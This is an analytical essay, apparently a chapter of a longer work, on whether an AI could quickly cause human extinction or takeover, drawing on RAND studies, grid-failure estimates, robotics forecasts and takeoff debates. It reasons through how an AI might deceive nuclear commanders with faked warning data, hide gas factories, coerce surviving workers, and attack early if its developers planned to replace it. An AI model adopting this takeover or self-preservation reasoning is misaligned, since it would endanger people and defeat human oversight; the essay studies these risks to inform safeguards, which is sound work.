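Luuk accepts that a catastrophe could still happen quickly in two ways. One is for the AI to act purely through computers, where it can run a great many tests in seconds each. Luuk's examples include financial transfers at machine speed and changes made to cloud computing systems with stolen login details. To slow this down, Luuk recommends putting "physics in the loop", such as a physical key that somebody has to turn before an important action can go ahead.

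In the other case, people have already built the dangerous system and allowed only a few people to authorise its use. The AI doesn't need to invent anything. It only needs to get past the authorisation, or find that none is required. In the Terminator story, Skynet is in this position in 1997, because the missiles it uses already exist.

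## Whether existing weapons could kill everyone, and how long it would take

Skynet takes the world by surprise with a full set of nuclear missiles, and about half of humanity survives. Three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy in the cold war, have examined whether a real AI could do better. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published their report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2025. Vermeer gave a shorter account of it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

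They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They expected people to be too adaptable, numerous and spread out for an AI to kill them all. A single convincing scenario would prove them wrong, so they tried to construct one from each of three dangers that people often say could end humanity: nuclear war, disease and climate change. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. A scenario that ended only in the collapse of society did not count.

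The researchers reasoned through scenarios and did the arithmetic. Nobody played against an opponent, although The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls the study a wargame. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, objected that a superintelligence would have no reason to limit itself to these three methods. That is true, and the study can't rule out a weapon nobody has thought of. But it uses known quantities, such as the number of warheads in the world, so other people can check its reasoning.

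### Twelve thousand warheads

Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. Suppose an AI could fire all of them, and each destroyed ordinary houses within five kilometres, which overestimates the damage from most of them.

area per warhead = π × 5² ≈ 79 square kilometres

12,000 × 79 ≈ 950,000 square kilometres

The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, so the blasts would cover a little over 0.6 per cent of it. That is enough to cover all the world's big cities, and the number of deaths would be enormous. But a great many people live in villages and small towns that no warhead would hit.

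Fallout and smoke would reach much further than the blasts. According to Vermeer's Scientific American article, there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland. An AI could also target the places with the most to burn, so that smoke would block the sun and ruin harvests, but this would still produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. Less ash might still be enough to kill everyone, although small mammals survived the meteor, and people would have tinned food to help them survive.

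Recent estimates of the deaths from a full-scale nuclear war run to more than five billion, mostly from hunger, which would leave about three billion people alive. The RAND researchers looked for a way an AI could make such a war kill everyone and found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction", as quoted in The Sociable.

The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* comes to the same conclusion, but its author agreed in the comments that this applies only to present arsenals. Countries had more than 70,000 warheads during the cold war and might build that many again. By the same arithmetic, 70,000 blasts would cover nearly 4 per cent of the land. Most people outside the cities would still be out of range, though the fallout and smoke could be much worse.

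### Disease and the people it misses

The researchers took disease more seriously. They could not determine whether an AI-made pandemic was a likely extinction risk, but they could not rule it out. Vermeer's article goes slightly further and calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat.

A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 survivors. That would be enough to save the species, since Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive it. To leave fewer than 5,000, a disease would have to kill all but one person in every 1.6 million.

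The researchers concluded that engineered diseases could probably come close to killing everyone who caught them. But the number of survivors also depends on how many people never catch them:

survivors = population × (1 − share infected × share of the infected who die)

If a disease killed everyone it infected but one person in a thousand avoided it, eight million people would survive, ten times as many as if everyone had caught the disease that kills 99.99 per cent. Some of them would be on remote islands or at sea, and others would have shut themselves away when they heard the news. Vermeer calls these isolated communities the key limitation, because the AI would have to find and kill them in some other way.

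The report also considers an attacker who combines weapons, so that one reaches people another has missed. This makes extinction more likely than the results for each weapon alone suggest. A small surviving population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Both points are reasonable, but neither means the attack would be quick.

### A gas that nobody could ignore

The researchers concluded that ordinary warming from carbon dioxide would not cause extinction, because people could move, to the poles if necessary. But industry can already make much stronger heat-trapping gases that last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tons of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year, would leave nowhere on Earth fit for people.

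The researchers called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". So a study that people usually cite as reassuring may contain a counterexample to its own hypothesis. The counterexample's connection to AI is much less clear. The researchers could not say what an AI would contribute, since the difficulty is mostly in building factories and keeping them secret.

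Keeping this secret would be hard. To make 300 megatons in ten years, an AI would need to produce 30 million tonnes a year, about a thirteenth of the output of the world's plastics industry. It would have to explain what the factories were for and deceive the scientists who measure the atmosphere, and eventually anyone who measured the temperature.

All of these weapons would also be dangerous in human hands, so Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the gases and watching more closely for new diseases, whatever one thinks about AI.

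### What the AI would need

Vermeer and colleagues concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had all of the following:

1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missiles or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide what it was doing;
4. the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

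They thought that somebody might build such an AI, perhaps unintentionally.

An AI might seek extinction only as a means to another goal, for the same reason that Russell's coffee machine presses its button. An AI that had already taken over might also cause extinction as a side effect, for example by covering farmland with power stations. The researchers found extinction implausible unless someone intended it, which is persuasive if people can still resist the AI but less so if they can't.

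If existing weapons always miss some people, an AI trying to kill everyone would have to keep running after the attack to hunt down the survivors, even though the staff of the power stations would be dead or in hiding. An AI that didn't mind shutting down could still start a nuclear war, but it probably could not kill everyone.

The list of abilities does not include speed. An AI that thinks 100 times faster than a person might acquire some of them sooner, but the researchers' scenarios would work just as well for a slow AI that had them.

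### Hours, months and decades

How fast each weapon kills depends mostly on physics and biology. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target, and one from a nearby submarine may take 15 or less. An AI that controlled all the missiles could therefore destroy most of the world's big cities within an hour or two. Radiation sickness would kill more people over the following days and weeks. Starvation would take longer, because most countries store some food and harvests would fail later.

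For a disease, suppose that the number of infections doubles every three days, which is roughly how fast Covid-19 spread in some places before the lockdowns. Getting from one person to eight billion takes the same 33 doublings as it would for Yudkowsky's machines:

33 × 3 days = 99 days

This is too fast for an outbreak that begins with one person, because people would stay home and the disease would begin to run out of people to infect. A faster start would shorten the spread, but infected people would still normally take days or weeks to die. The isolated communities might last for years.

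The gases would be slowest, because the factories would need years to make them and the oceans would take decades to warm fully. The times in this table are rough estimates on this basis, not RAND's figures. They are counted from the first launch, infection or release of gas.

| Weapon | First mass deaths | Most of the deaths | Could it kill everyone? | Everyone dead within hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
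| Nuclear weapons | Under an hour | Months to two years | Probably not | No |
| Disease | Weeks | Months to a year or more | Possibly, if the AI also reached isolated groups | No |
| Heat-trapping gases | Years | Decades | Yes, if nobody stopped production | No |

The strong conclusion of the argument from speed depends on a weapon that doesn't exist yet. The fastest existing weapon would leave billions of survivors, and the only one that the researchers called a true extinction threat would take decades.

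The attack time of a nuclear war could still be short, because people may lose the ability to resist long before the last of them dies. Missiles could kill most of the world's political and military leaders within hours. The survivors would then have to organise a defence without governments and, in many places, without telephones. An AI that wanted to benefit from this would have to spare enough power stations and data centres for its own use, which it could do if it chose the targets.

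### Who can order a launch

In *Terminator 2*, Congress funds a system that takes people out of strategic defence, but real governments have so far kept people involved. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and he needs nobody else's agreement. He proves his identity with a code, officers send the order to the crews, and the crews check it against codes in their own safes. In an underground launch centre, two officers must then turn their keys together.

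In Russia the order also comes from the president. The defence minister and the chief of the general staff have communication cases linked to his, and outside experts disagree about whether one of them must approve. In China the authority belongs to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs.

Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s that Russia has reportedly kept, is probably the closest thing to Skynet that anyone has built. By most accounts, it looks for signs of a nuclear attack and checks whether the leadership is still in contact. If the leaders seem to be dead, it passes the power to launch to a few officers in a deep bunker, who decide whether to use it.

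All these arrangements are chokepoints. The RAND researchers considered three ways for an AI to get past them:

- A government could deliberately give AI a part in the decision.
- The AI could deceive the people who have the authority, either with propaganda about an enemy or with false technical data.
- The AI could break into the systems and take control without permission.

Deception is the hardest of these to prevent with a rule requiring human control. If an AI fakes an enemy attack and a president orders a launch in response, a human has still made the decision, as the rule requires. The president would also have to decide quickly, because the missiles would appear to be half an hour or less away.

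On 9 November 1979, computers at the American air defence headquarters mistakenly showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked with the radar stations and the warning satellites, which had detected nothing. An AI that wanted to deceive officers deliberately would have to fake the radar and satellite reports too, and keep them consistent while suspicious people asked questions. This would be difficult, though perhaps not for an AI that had spent years inside the networks.

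The Existential Risk Observatory points out that the RAND report treats both deception and unauthorised control as serious risks. RAND's researchers dismissed them as causes of extinction mainly because a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. So even if they are right about extinction, an AI might still be able to start a nuclear war.

### What governments have agreed

In September 2024, officials from nearly 100 countries met in Seoul to discuss military AI and adopted a text on keeping people in control of nuclear weapons. The text was not legally binding, and China did not sign it, according to Fortune (2024). Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that neither country joined the declaration at a later summit in the same series, in A Coruña, Spain.

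The two countries' clearest commitment came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi met in Peru. The White House said both leaders had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary made the same point, according to Reuters' *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. Reaching that commitment took a year of what CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) calls "grinding diplomacy".

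The agreement probably didn't require either side to give up much. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it did not come from any fear that either country was about to hand its weapons to an AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). It was still useful, because a government that believes its rival has automated its missiles has a reason to do the same. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) credits the agreement with reducing concern about automated launches.

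The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi had reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026. He told CNBC that people should always be involved in military decisions made with superintelligence, which "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent did not mention nuclear launches, though they are presumably major military actions.

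Neither government published a text of this understanding or explained how it would be enforced (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Trump spoke only of "joint guardrails", and Xi of keeping AI under human control. At the same summit, China, Russia and the United States issued a written declaration in which they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but it doesn't mention AI (full text in Xinhua, 2026, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*).

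Even a binding treaty would address only one of RAND's three routes, the one in which a government deliberately hands over the decision. The treaty would not bind a hostile AI, so governments also need secure networks, independent sources of warning and perhaps more time to decide, to stop the AI from deceiving a president or breaking into a command system. The US-Chinese statements also leave out the other seven nuclear powers. An AI would need only one of them to make a mistake, although it would then have far fewer than 12,000 warheads unless the others retaliated.

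### Rotterdam, 1940

The Existential Risk Observatory mainly objects that the RAND study measures the wrong thing. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the country they want. They kill enough people, or destroy enough weapons, to convince the rest that fighting is pointless. The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam on 14 May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, then surrendered.

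1,150 / 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013 per cent

At the same rate, a population of eight billion would give in after about a million deaths. To cause extinction by RAND's standard, an AI would have to kill nearly 8,000 times as many people.

The figure is too low even for the Netherlands, because the bombing came at the end of a five-day war. Counting all the Dutch soldiers and civilians who died in those five days would raise it to about 0.05 per cent. That is still tiny, so the correction weakens the argument only slightly.

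The German army's presence in the Netherlands matters more. When the bombers came, German troops held the south bank of the river in Rotterdam and had overrun much of the country. The Dutch had little hope of driving them out, and the Germans threatened to bomb Utrecht next. In Britain, German bombing killed about 43,000 civilians between September 1940 and May 1941. That was roughly 0.09 per cent of the population, about seven times the share of the Dutch population killed in Rotterdam, but no German army had crossed the Channel, and Britain did not surrender.

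Japan surrendered in August 1945 before anyone invaded its main islands. By then, though, it had lost most of its navy, American bombers had burned many of its cities and dropped two atomic bombs, the Soviet Union had just attacked, and an invasion was coming. Surrender also requires a government that can order people to stop fighting, and some hope that they will be better off if they do. People who believed that an AI meant to kill them all would have no reason to surrender, so the AI would do better to offer terms, whether or not it planned to honor them.

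So the analogy works only if the AI has something to use in place of an army. That could be robots, weapons that people had already automated, or people themselves. The Observatory suggests that an AI could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire whomever it needed, or use the media to persuade people not to resist. The occupation of the Netherlands offers some support for this, since the Germans ran the country largely through Dutch officials and police who stayed in their jobs. An AI could put a lot of pressure on officials like these if it controlled the country's electricity and payments, but not if it had only a few stolen servers.

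The Netherlands is also an imperfect example of takeover because Allied armies from outside defeated the Germans and freed it five years later. If an AI controlled the whole world, no outside army could come to the rescue. But the AI would first have to defeat every country that might send one, including several with nuclear weapons, and the surrender of one country does not oblige the next to surrender.

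### From extinction to takeover

RAND and the Observatory disagree partly about what counts as the worst outcome. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, explains that "existential risk" covers both extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of intelligent life's potential for a desirable future. A permanent takeover could qualify even if most people lived through it. Vermeer and colleagues deliberately and sensibly set such outcomes aside to keep their question manageable. But their strongest argument, that the last survivors would be hard to reach, therefore has almost no force against the possibility of takeover. A few thousand people on remote islands would be enough to continue the species, but they could hardly retake the world from an AI that controlled everything else.

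Other parts of the study still apply to an AI that wanted to take over. It would need to control important physical systems, and it would have to deceive people or win their help. It would not need to aim for extinction, and it could keep people alive to maintain its machines. These requirements are weaker than RAND's list, but each is still demanding, and the AI would have to prevent any people it left alive from rebelling.

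The slow weapons could also do more after a takeover than before one. The heat-trapping gases would fail as a surprise attack, because people would have years to find the factories and close them. After a takeover, nobody could close the factories, and an AI that wanted the planet to itself could run them for as long as it liked.

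## Whether an AI could do without the people who keep it running

An AI that killed everyone would have nobody left to run its power stations. Premise 3 of the argument from speed is that it could manage without them. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published a case against this premise in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a reply to Yudkowsky's picture of everybody falling over dead within the same second. (TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.) The argument has five steps:

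1. An AI needs electricity and working chips.
2. People supply both.
3. If everyone died suddenly in a world like today's, the AI would therefore soon stop running too.
4. An AI with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them.
5. Such an AI would therefore not kill everyone until it was confident that it could replace them.

The first two steps are clearly true of the AI systems of 2026. One reader of the post agreed that an AI would need people for some time, but thought the interesting question was how long. The post does not address that question. The answer depends on which supplies run out first and how hard they are to replace.

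### How long the electricity would last

Una, an engineer who had spent many months in power station control rooms, estimated in *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?* how long North American power stations would run if their staff disappeared within a few hours. Una's experience makes the estimate more serious than the title suggests.

Without people, coal plants would shut down first. Somebody has to push the coal onto a conveyor with a bulldozer, and an operator has to respond to an alarm every one to three hours, so many plants would stop within 12 to 18 hours. Gas plants would run until the pressure fell in the pipelines, probably after one to three days. Nuclear plants might last a few days to a week, and hydroelectric dams days or weeks. But the grid would fail before many of its power stations did, because each plant that shuts down puts more strain on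 the rest. Una guessed that most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24 hours. Coal supplied about half of American electricity when Una made that estimate and supplies far less now, so the details have changed. But gas plants have replaced much of the coal, and they depend on pipelines.

A grid can also collapse much faster than that. On 28 April 2025, the power systems of Spain and Portugal went down in less than 90 seconds, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Engineers needed up to 16 hours to restore them. Several regions tried and failed to restart from their own power stations, so they needed power from neighbouring regions. Spain also drew power from France and Morocco, whose grids were still working. After a worldwide collapse, no neighbouring country would have a working grid to draw on.

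Data centres have their own generators. Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom* reports that these can run for up to 96 hours on the fuel stored on site. The engines could last longer than the fuel. Marqusee and Stringer (2023), in *Distributed Energy Resource (DER) Reliability for Backup Electric Power Systems*, recommend assuming that a well-maintained diesel generator runs for 1,100 hours, on average, before it fails, and that it is available 99.5 per cent of the time. The chance that one generator starts and then runs for the full 96 hours is:

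0.995 × e^(−96/1,100) ≈ 0.91

National Geographic is gloomier, and gives most generators only a day or two with nobody there to check the oil and refill the tanks.

Solar panels need no fuel deliveries. According to Marqusee and Stringer's figures, a solar installation that sends all its power through one central converter runs for about a year and a half before it fails, and one with several converters runs much longer. Batteries last more than 10,000 hours, or about 14 months. These figures are meant for blackouts of up to two weeks, so they are only a rough guide to performance over years.

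The computers themselves need little attention. In 2018, Microsoft sank 864 servers off Orkney in a sealed container filled with nitrogen and cooled by seawater. When the company raised the container two years later, only eight servers had failed, according to ITPro's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years*. Microsoft's *Project Natick* page puts the failure rate at one-eighth that of similar servers on land. Today's AI chips run much hotter and might not do as well.

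| What the AI relies on | How long it might last with nobody there | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the North American grid | About a day | Power stations shutting down |
| A data centre's diesel generators | Up to four days | Lack of fuel |
| Solar panels and batteries | A year or more | Broken equipment |
| AI chips | Five to seven years | Wear |

Chips can work for years, according to AI Impacts, but if an AI killed everyone today, most of its chips would have no electricity by the end of the first week.

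Una's times are for a grid with nobody at the controls, but an AI could be running it. Una thought that, with enough warning, operators could split the grid into separate islands and keep nuclear plants running for perhaps a year or more, until they needed new fuel. An AI that had taken over the control rooms could try the same, though it could not free a stuck valve. It could also arrange beforehand for one data centre to have a large solar farm and plenty of batteries, which would not look odd because companies build these anyway. Electricity is the AI's most urgent problem, but also one of the easiest for a small AI settlement to solve in advance.

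### Why chips are harder to replace

An AI could prepare for the loss of the chip industry by stockpiling chips. To run a data centre for 30 years on chips that last six, it would need five full sets, including the first. It would not have to buy them all, because it could take chips from other data centres once people were dead. An AI that could run on 1 per cent of the world's AI chips would then have 99 spare sets, enough in theory for nearly 600 years. Spares deteriorate in storage, and something would have to fetch and fit them. Even so, an AI that was content to stay small might not need newly made chips for decades, a possibility AI Impacts overlooks. One that wanted to grow would need chip factories much sooner.

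Chip-making starts with very pure quartz, which workers mine and turn into silicon wafers. Lithography machines then print the circuits onto the wafers with light. AI Impacts points out that only a few companies, scattered around the world, can do each step, and that much of what their engineers know is not written down. New engineers learn it by working alongside experienced ones. Other organisations have found this expertise difficult to copy.

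In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate how much needing people would hold an AI back. Cotra studies AI risk at the research organisation METR, and Lee is a journalist who has written a lot about robots. Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong.

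An AI that had read every textbook would know how the machine worked but not what those settings were. It would have to find them by trial and error, so it would again be limited by how long experiments take. A modern chip spends around three months in the factory, so a mistake that shows up only in the finished chip can take that long to discover.

Cotra answers that automating the Taiwanese workers' jobs would be profitable, so companies may train AI systems on this knowledge. Cotra also suggests that future AI systems may be good enough at learning new tasks to do the job badly at first and then improve. A commenter on the AI Impacts post similarly doubted that people have any know-how that an AI could not recreate, given senses and hands at least as good as theirs. An AI might also choose simpler methods, such as drawing circuits with electron beams. The machines that do this are probably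 easier to build than the ones that print circuits with light, but people seldom use them for mass production because they are so slow. These are good reasons to think that an AI could eventually make chips, but they all assume that it has hands, and they do not show that it could make chips before its old ones wore out.

### Robots without nanotechnology

The futurist Alexey Turchin argues that to kill everyone and survive, an AI would need robots that can run an economy by themselves. Without robots, it could still kill everyone and itself, or rule the world by making people do the work.

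The microscopic machines in Yudkowsky's scenario would be ideal because they would be hard to see, quick to multiply and independent of the power grid. Turchin thinks ordinary robots would also work. Even if microscopic machines are impossible and no AI ever becomes vastly cleverer than people, an AI could still take over one country through people it controlled, have robots build more robots there for about a year, and then attack the rest of the world with several kinds of weapon at once.

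This version needs no unknown technology, which makes it easier to believe than Yudkowsky's, but it gives up most of the speed. Turchin accepts that the robots' country would be easy to attack while it was still building, and that its industry would have to grow to about the size of the world economy. A year looks far too short for that. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used US government data on what 402 industries buy from each other to work out how fast a fully automated economy could grow. The answer was that it could double its output roughly every year. If the robots' country began with 1 per cent of world output, it would need:

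log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 doublings

That is between six and seven years at Binder's rate. Binder thinks the true rate would be higher, because the data come from factories designed around human workers. But the calculation assumes that the economy is already fully automated, and automating it would also take years.

Once everyone was dead, the AI could start with a few robots that built others from salvaged parts. This works only if each robot helps to build more than one other before it breaks down. A robot that lasts a week would have to do its share of the work in that time, using parts from cars and vacuum cleaners, and its successor would probably be worse. By this standard, Skynet attacked too early, because a nuclear war would have destroyed many of the mines, ports and chip plants it needed to build its robots.

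### Robots in 2026

Manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a lower count of about 19,100. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026) gives an estimate of about 13,000 for all of 2025.

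Few of these robots do the kind of work that would keep an AI running. By Counterpoint Research's count, more than 60 per cent went to entertainment, research and producing training data. Another 13 per cent went to manufacturing and 5 per cent to warehouses, a total of about 4,000 robots in six months. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses above 70 per cent, perhaps because it counts robots hired out for performances as commercial. Neither count includes the millions of robot arms in factories, which are strong and precise but mostly repeat one task.

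Cotra thinks humanoid robots aren't very useful today mainly because their brains are bad. If so, better AI would quickly improve them. Lee puts more of the blame on their bodies. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it. A human body can also work for decades and heal from cuts, whereas a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. Binder sides with Cotra and points out that amputees have farmed and welded with a simple two-pronged hook that has no sense of touch. This is a good argument that robots could do useful work without humanlike hands, but it doesn't address Lee's point about repairs.

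Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. Suppose that the number is 30 million, that companies ship 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026, as Counterpoint Research expects, and that shipments double every year. By the end of 2035, the total would be:

50,000 × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 51 million

The total would pass 30 million during that year. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts growth at almost this rate until 2030. But the calculation assumes that every robot can do one person's job and that none wears out, and neither assumption is close to true yet.

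In Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about the future of AI, Cotra defined a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thinks one might exist within five years and probably will within ten. Lee puts the chance of one within 20 years at less than 10 per cent, and his median estimate is 50 years. He remembers watching a delivery robot that seemed ready to spread everywhere. Six years later its maker was much bigger, but the robots were still not everywhere, even though they had needed no great technical breakthrough.

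In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, another RAND paper, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) find it plausible that somebody could build a generally capable robot with human-level AI in the near future. They warn that a single software update might then put millions of robots, including cars and drones, under hostile control. They mainly discuss attacks, such as robots carrying explosives to fuel tanks, but robots that can do that could also replace the staff of a power station. The riskiest robots would move freely, handle objects skilfully and run an advanced AI on their own computers.

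Vermeer and colleagues suggest favouring specialised robots and allowing software updates only by cable, at authorised charging stations. Specialised robots would also keep an AI dependent on people for longer. Lee expects most companies to prefer such robots anyway, with a person nearby to bring the parts and do the last 1 per cent of the job.

### Keeping some people alive

Until robots could do that last 1 per cent, an AI could keep people to do it. AI Impacts doubts that an AI could enslave or persuade everyone it needed, because the skills are spread across so many countries. This objection is weak if the AI has taken over quietly, because engineers already work for wages and need not know who ultimately pays them. It is much stronger after a massacre, because the survivors would know what the AI had done.

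The number of workers matters too. A data centre in Virginia needs only about 50 people to operate it, according to George Mason University (2026), though up to 1,500 may have built it. Most of the people an AI depends on are elsewhere. Cotra imagines a small group of unskilled workers who wear cameras on their heads and take instructions from an AI through earpieces. She suggests that a few thousand might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. Lee thinks it would take far more, because the jobs that robots can't finish are scattered around the world, such as at a mine in Chile if the AI needs a metal from there.

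Keeping human workers helps an AI that wants a takeover but not one that wants extinction soon, since tens of millions of workers would need food, homes and doctors, and many would have families. One commenter on the AI Impacts post expected that the most efficient path to independence for a greedy AI would involve keeping some people for several generations.

### An AI that does not mind stopping

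None of this would deter an AI that did not care whether it survived. AI Impacts accepts that, but replies that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize power or kill everyone. Russell's coffee machine is a partial exception, because it needs to keep running only until the coffee arrives but would still kill a person who got in its way. However, it is hard to think of a short task that would require killing everyone.

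An AI might also destroy itself by mistake. Another commenter imagined one that plays the part of a villain without thinking through the consequences. It seizes enough computers and power supplies to cause a disaster, and then nobody is there to do the maintenance it needs. Such an AI could appear earlier than one able to plan for its own survival, because it would not have to be as capable.

Even an AI that wanted to survive might attack before it was sure it could keep itself running without people. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of doing so if it attacks now. If it waits until it has robots, it will certainly survive the attack, but people may discover its plans and shut it down first. Waiting is better as long as its chance of staying undetected is above 10 per cent. An AI whose developers planned to replace it next month might put that chance close to zero, which would make attacking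 now the better choice.

### What automation changes

For an AI that wants to survive, the self-destruction argument implies a longer preparation time but has much less bearing on the attack time. An AI that took 15 years to become independent could still attack within an hour, if it had a weapon that worked that fast and spared its own power stations and factories.

How much preparation the AI would have to do itself depends on what people have already automated. In 2026, it would have to build most of what it needed, but companies have good commercial reasons to put robots into chip factories and power stations. Binder expects that once AI can do all human intellectual work, investors will raise robot production from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also predicts that the first millions of robots will take years to build, even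 with a perfected design, and that AI systems will direct human workers in the meantime.

In that economy a hostile AI could do its job, help design the robots and wait, without needing a secret factory or a captured country. AI Impacts argues that people would notice an AI practising chip-making more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. That is true in 2026, but an AI that made chips would arouse no suspicion if people had asked it to make them.

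People could deliberately keep some essential jobs for themselves, and this might limit production less than it seems. Binder estimates that if robots could do all but one task in 20, production could still grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone could move to the remaining task. Such an economy would be very rich but would still stop if people stopped working. But each company could save money by automating the last task too, and a country that allowed this would grow faster than one that didn't.

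Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain of production behind AI and track each year how many people it needs. If the number fell from tens of millions to a few thousand, an AI could get by with a small group of people who joined it willingly or under threat.

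## Whether people would have warning

If robots began to replace the last few thousand essential workers, anyone counting those workers would know that an AI might soon be able to operate without people. Premise 4 of the argument from speed is that people would have no usable warning, either of this kind or any other.

People could fail to see an attack coming because AI abilities jumped so suddenly that nobody was expecting a dangerous system yet. They could also miss it if abilities rose slowly and in plain view, but an AI hid what it planned to do with them. A slower takeoff would give people more notice of dangerous abilities, but it would have little effect on whether they detected a hidden plan.

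### How suddenly AI could improve

People would have the least warning, and parliaments would have no time to pass a law, if the intelligence explosion Good described took only minutes or days, as in Bostrom's fast takeoff. A researcher who left an unremarkable AI running on Friday evening might come back on Monday to find that it had become superintelligent.

Christiano argued for a more gradual rise in a 2018 essay. He predicted that world economic output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. At the usual growth rate of about 3 per cent a year, output takes more than 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year, which people would notice.

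He reasoned that because many companies compete to make AI useful, somebody will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an extremely powerful one, and the slightly worse one will already have changed the world a great deal. People who expected a jump pointed to human evolution. Our brains are only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, but we have been to the Moon. Christiano answered that natural selection had never favoured chimpanzees for their skill with technology, so there were large, easy gains left to make. AI companies already work hard to make their systems useful, so they are less likely to leave such gains unmade.

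This is a good argument against a takeoff over a weekend, but a gradual takeoff can still be quick. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has compared it to Mount Everest, whose slope has no sudden jumps but is still dangerously steep.

### What forecasters expected in late 2026

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario, in April 2025. The group's forecasts moved sharply in November 2026, after the research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the scenario.

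All the project's forecasters now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means roughly that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Their methods gave arrival dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

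Less than three months earlier, the chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November was below 4 per cent in even the project's most aggressive forecast. These forecasters follow AI closely and were still surprised. They changed their minds because of evidence about what was happening inside one company, which outsiders cannot easily see. Lifland and colleagues admit that their hurried update may contain errors but doubt that these would change the main conclusions.

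Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20 per cent, according to Patel's podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50 per cent. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems could keep making AI research more efficient without more computers or more real-world data. If they could, Erdil says, the world might get about ten years of progress in six months. That is 20 times the normal pace. If it lasted for a year, 20 years' worth of progress would happen while a law that took a year to pass was still being made.

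Christiano now expects AI to advance very quickly. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he told Patel there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent. He also thought the companies' risk assessment and governance were probably too immature "to notice when things are starting to go off the rails".

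The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who covered the interview in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), thinks the world Christiano describes is much like the one Christiano would have described in 2016, apart from the timing. That is mostly right, since Christiano's gradual takeoff always ended in extremely fast growth. But if superintelligence did arrive in 2027, it would come without the four-year doubling of the world economy that was supposed to precede it, because the economy is still growing at about its usual rate.

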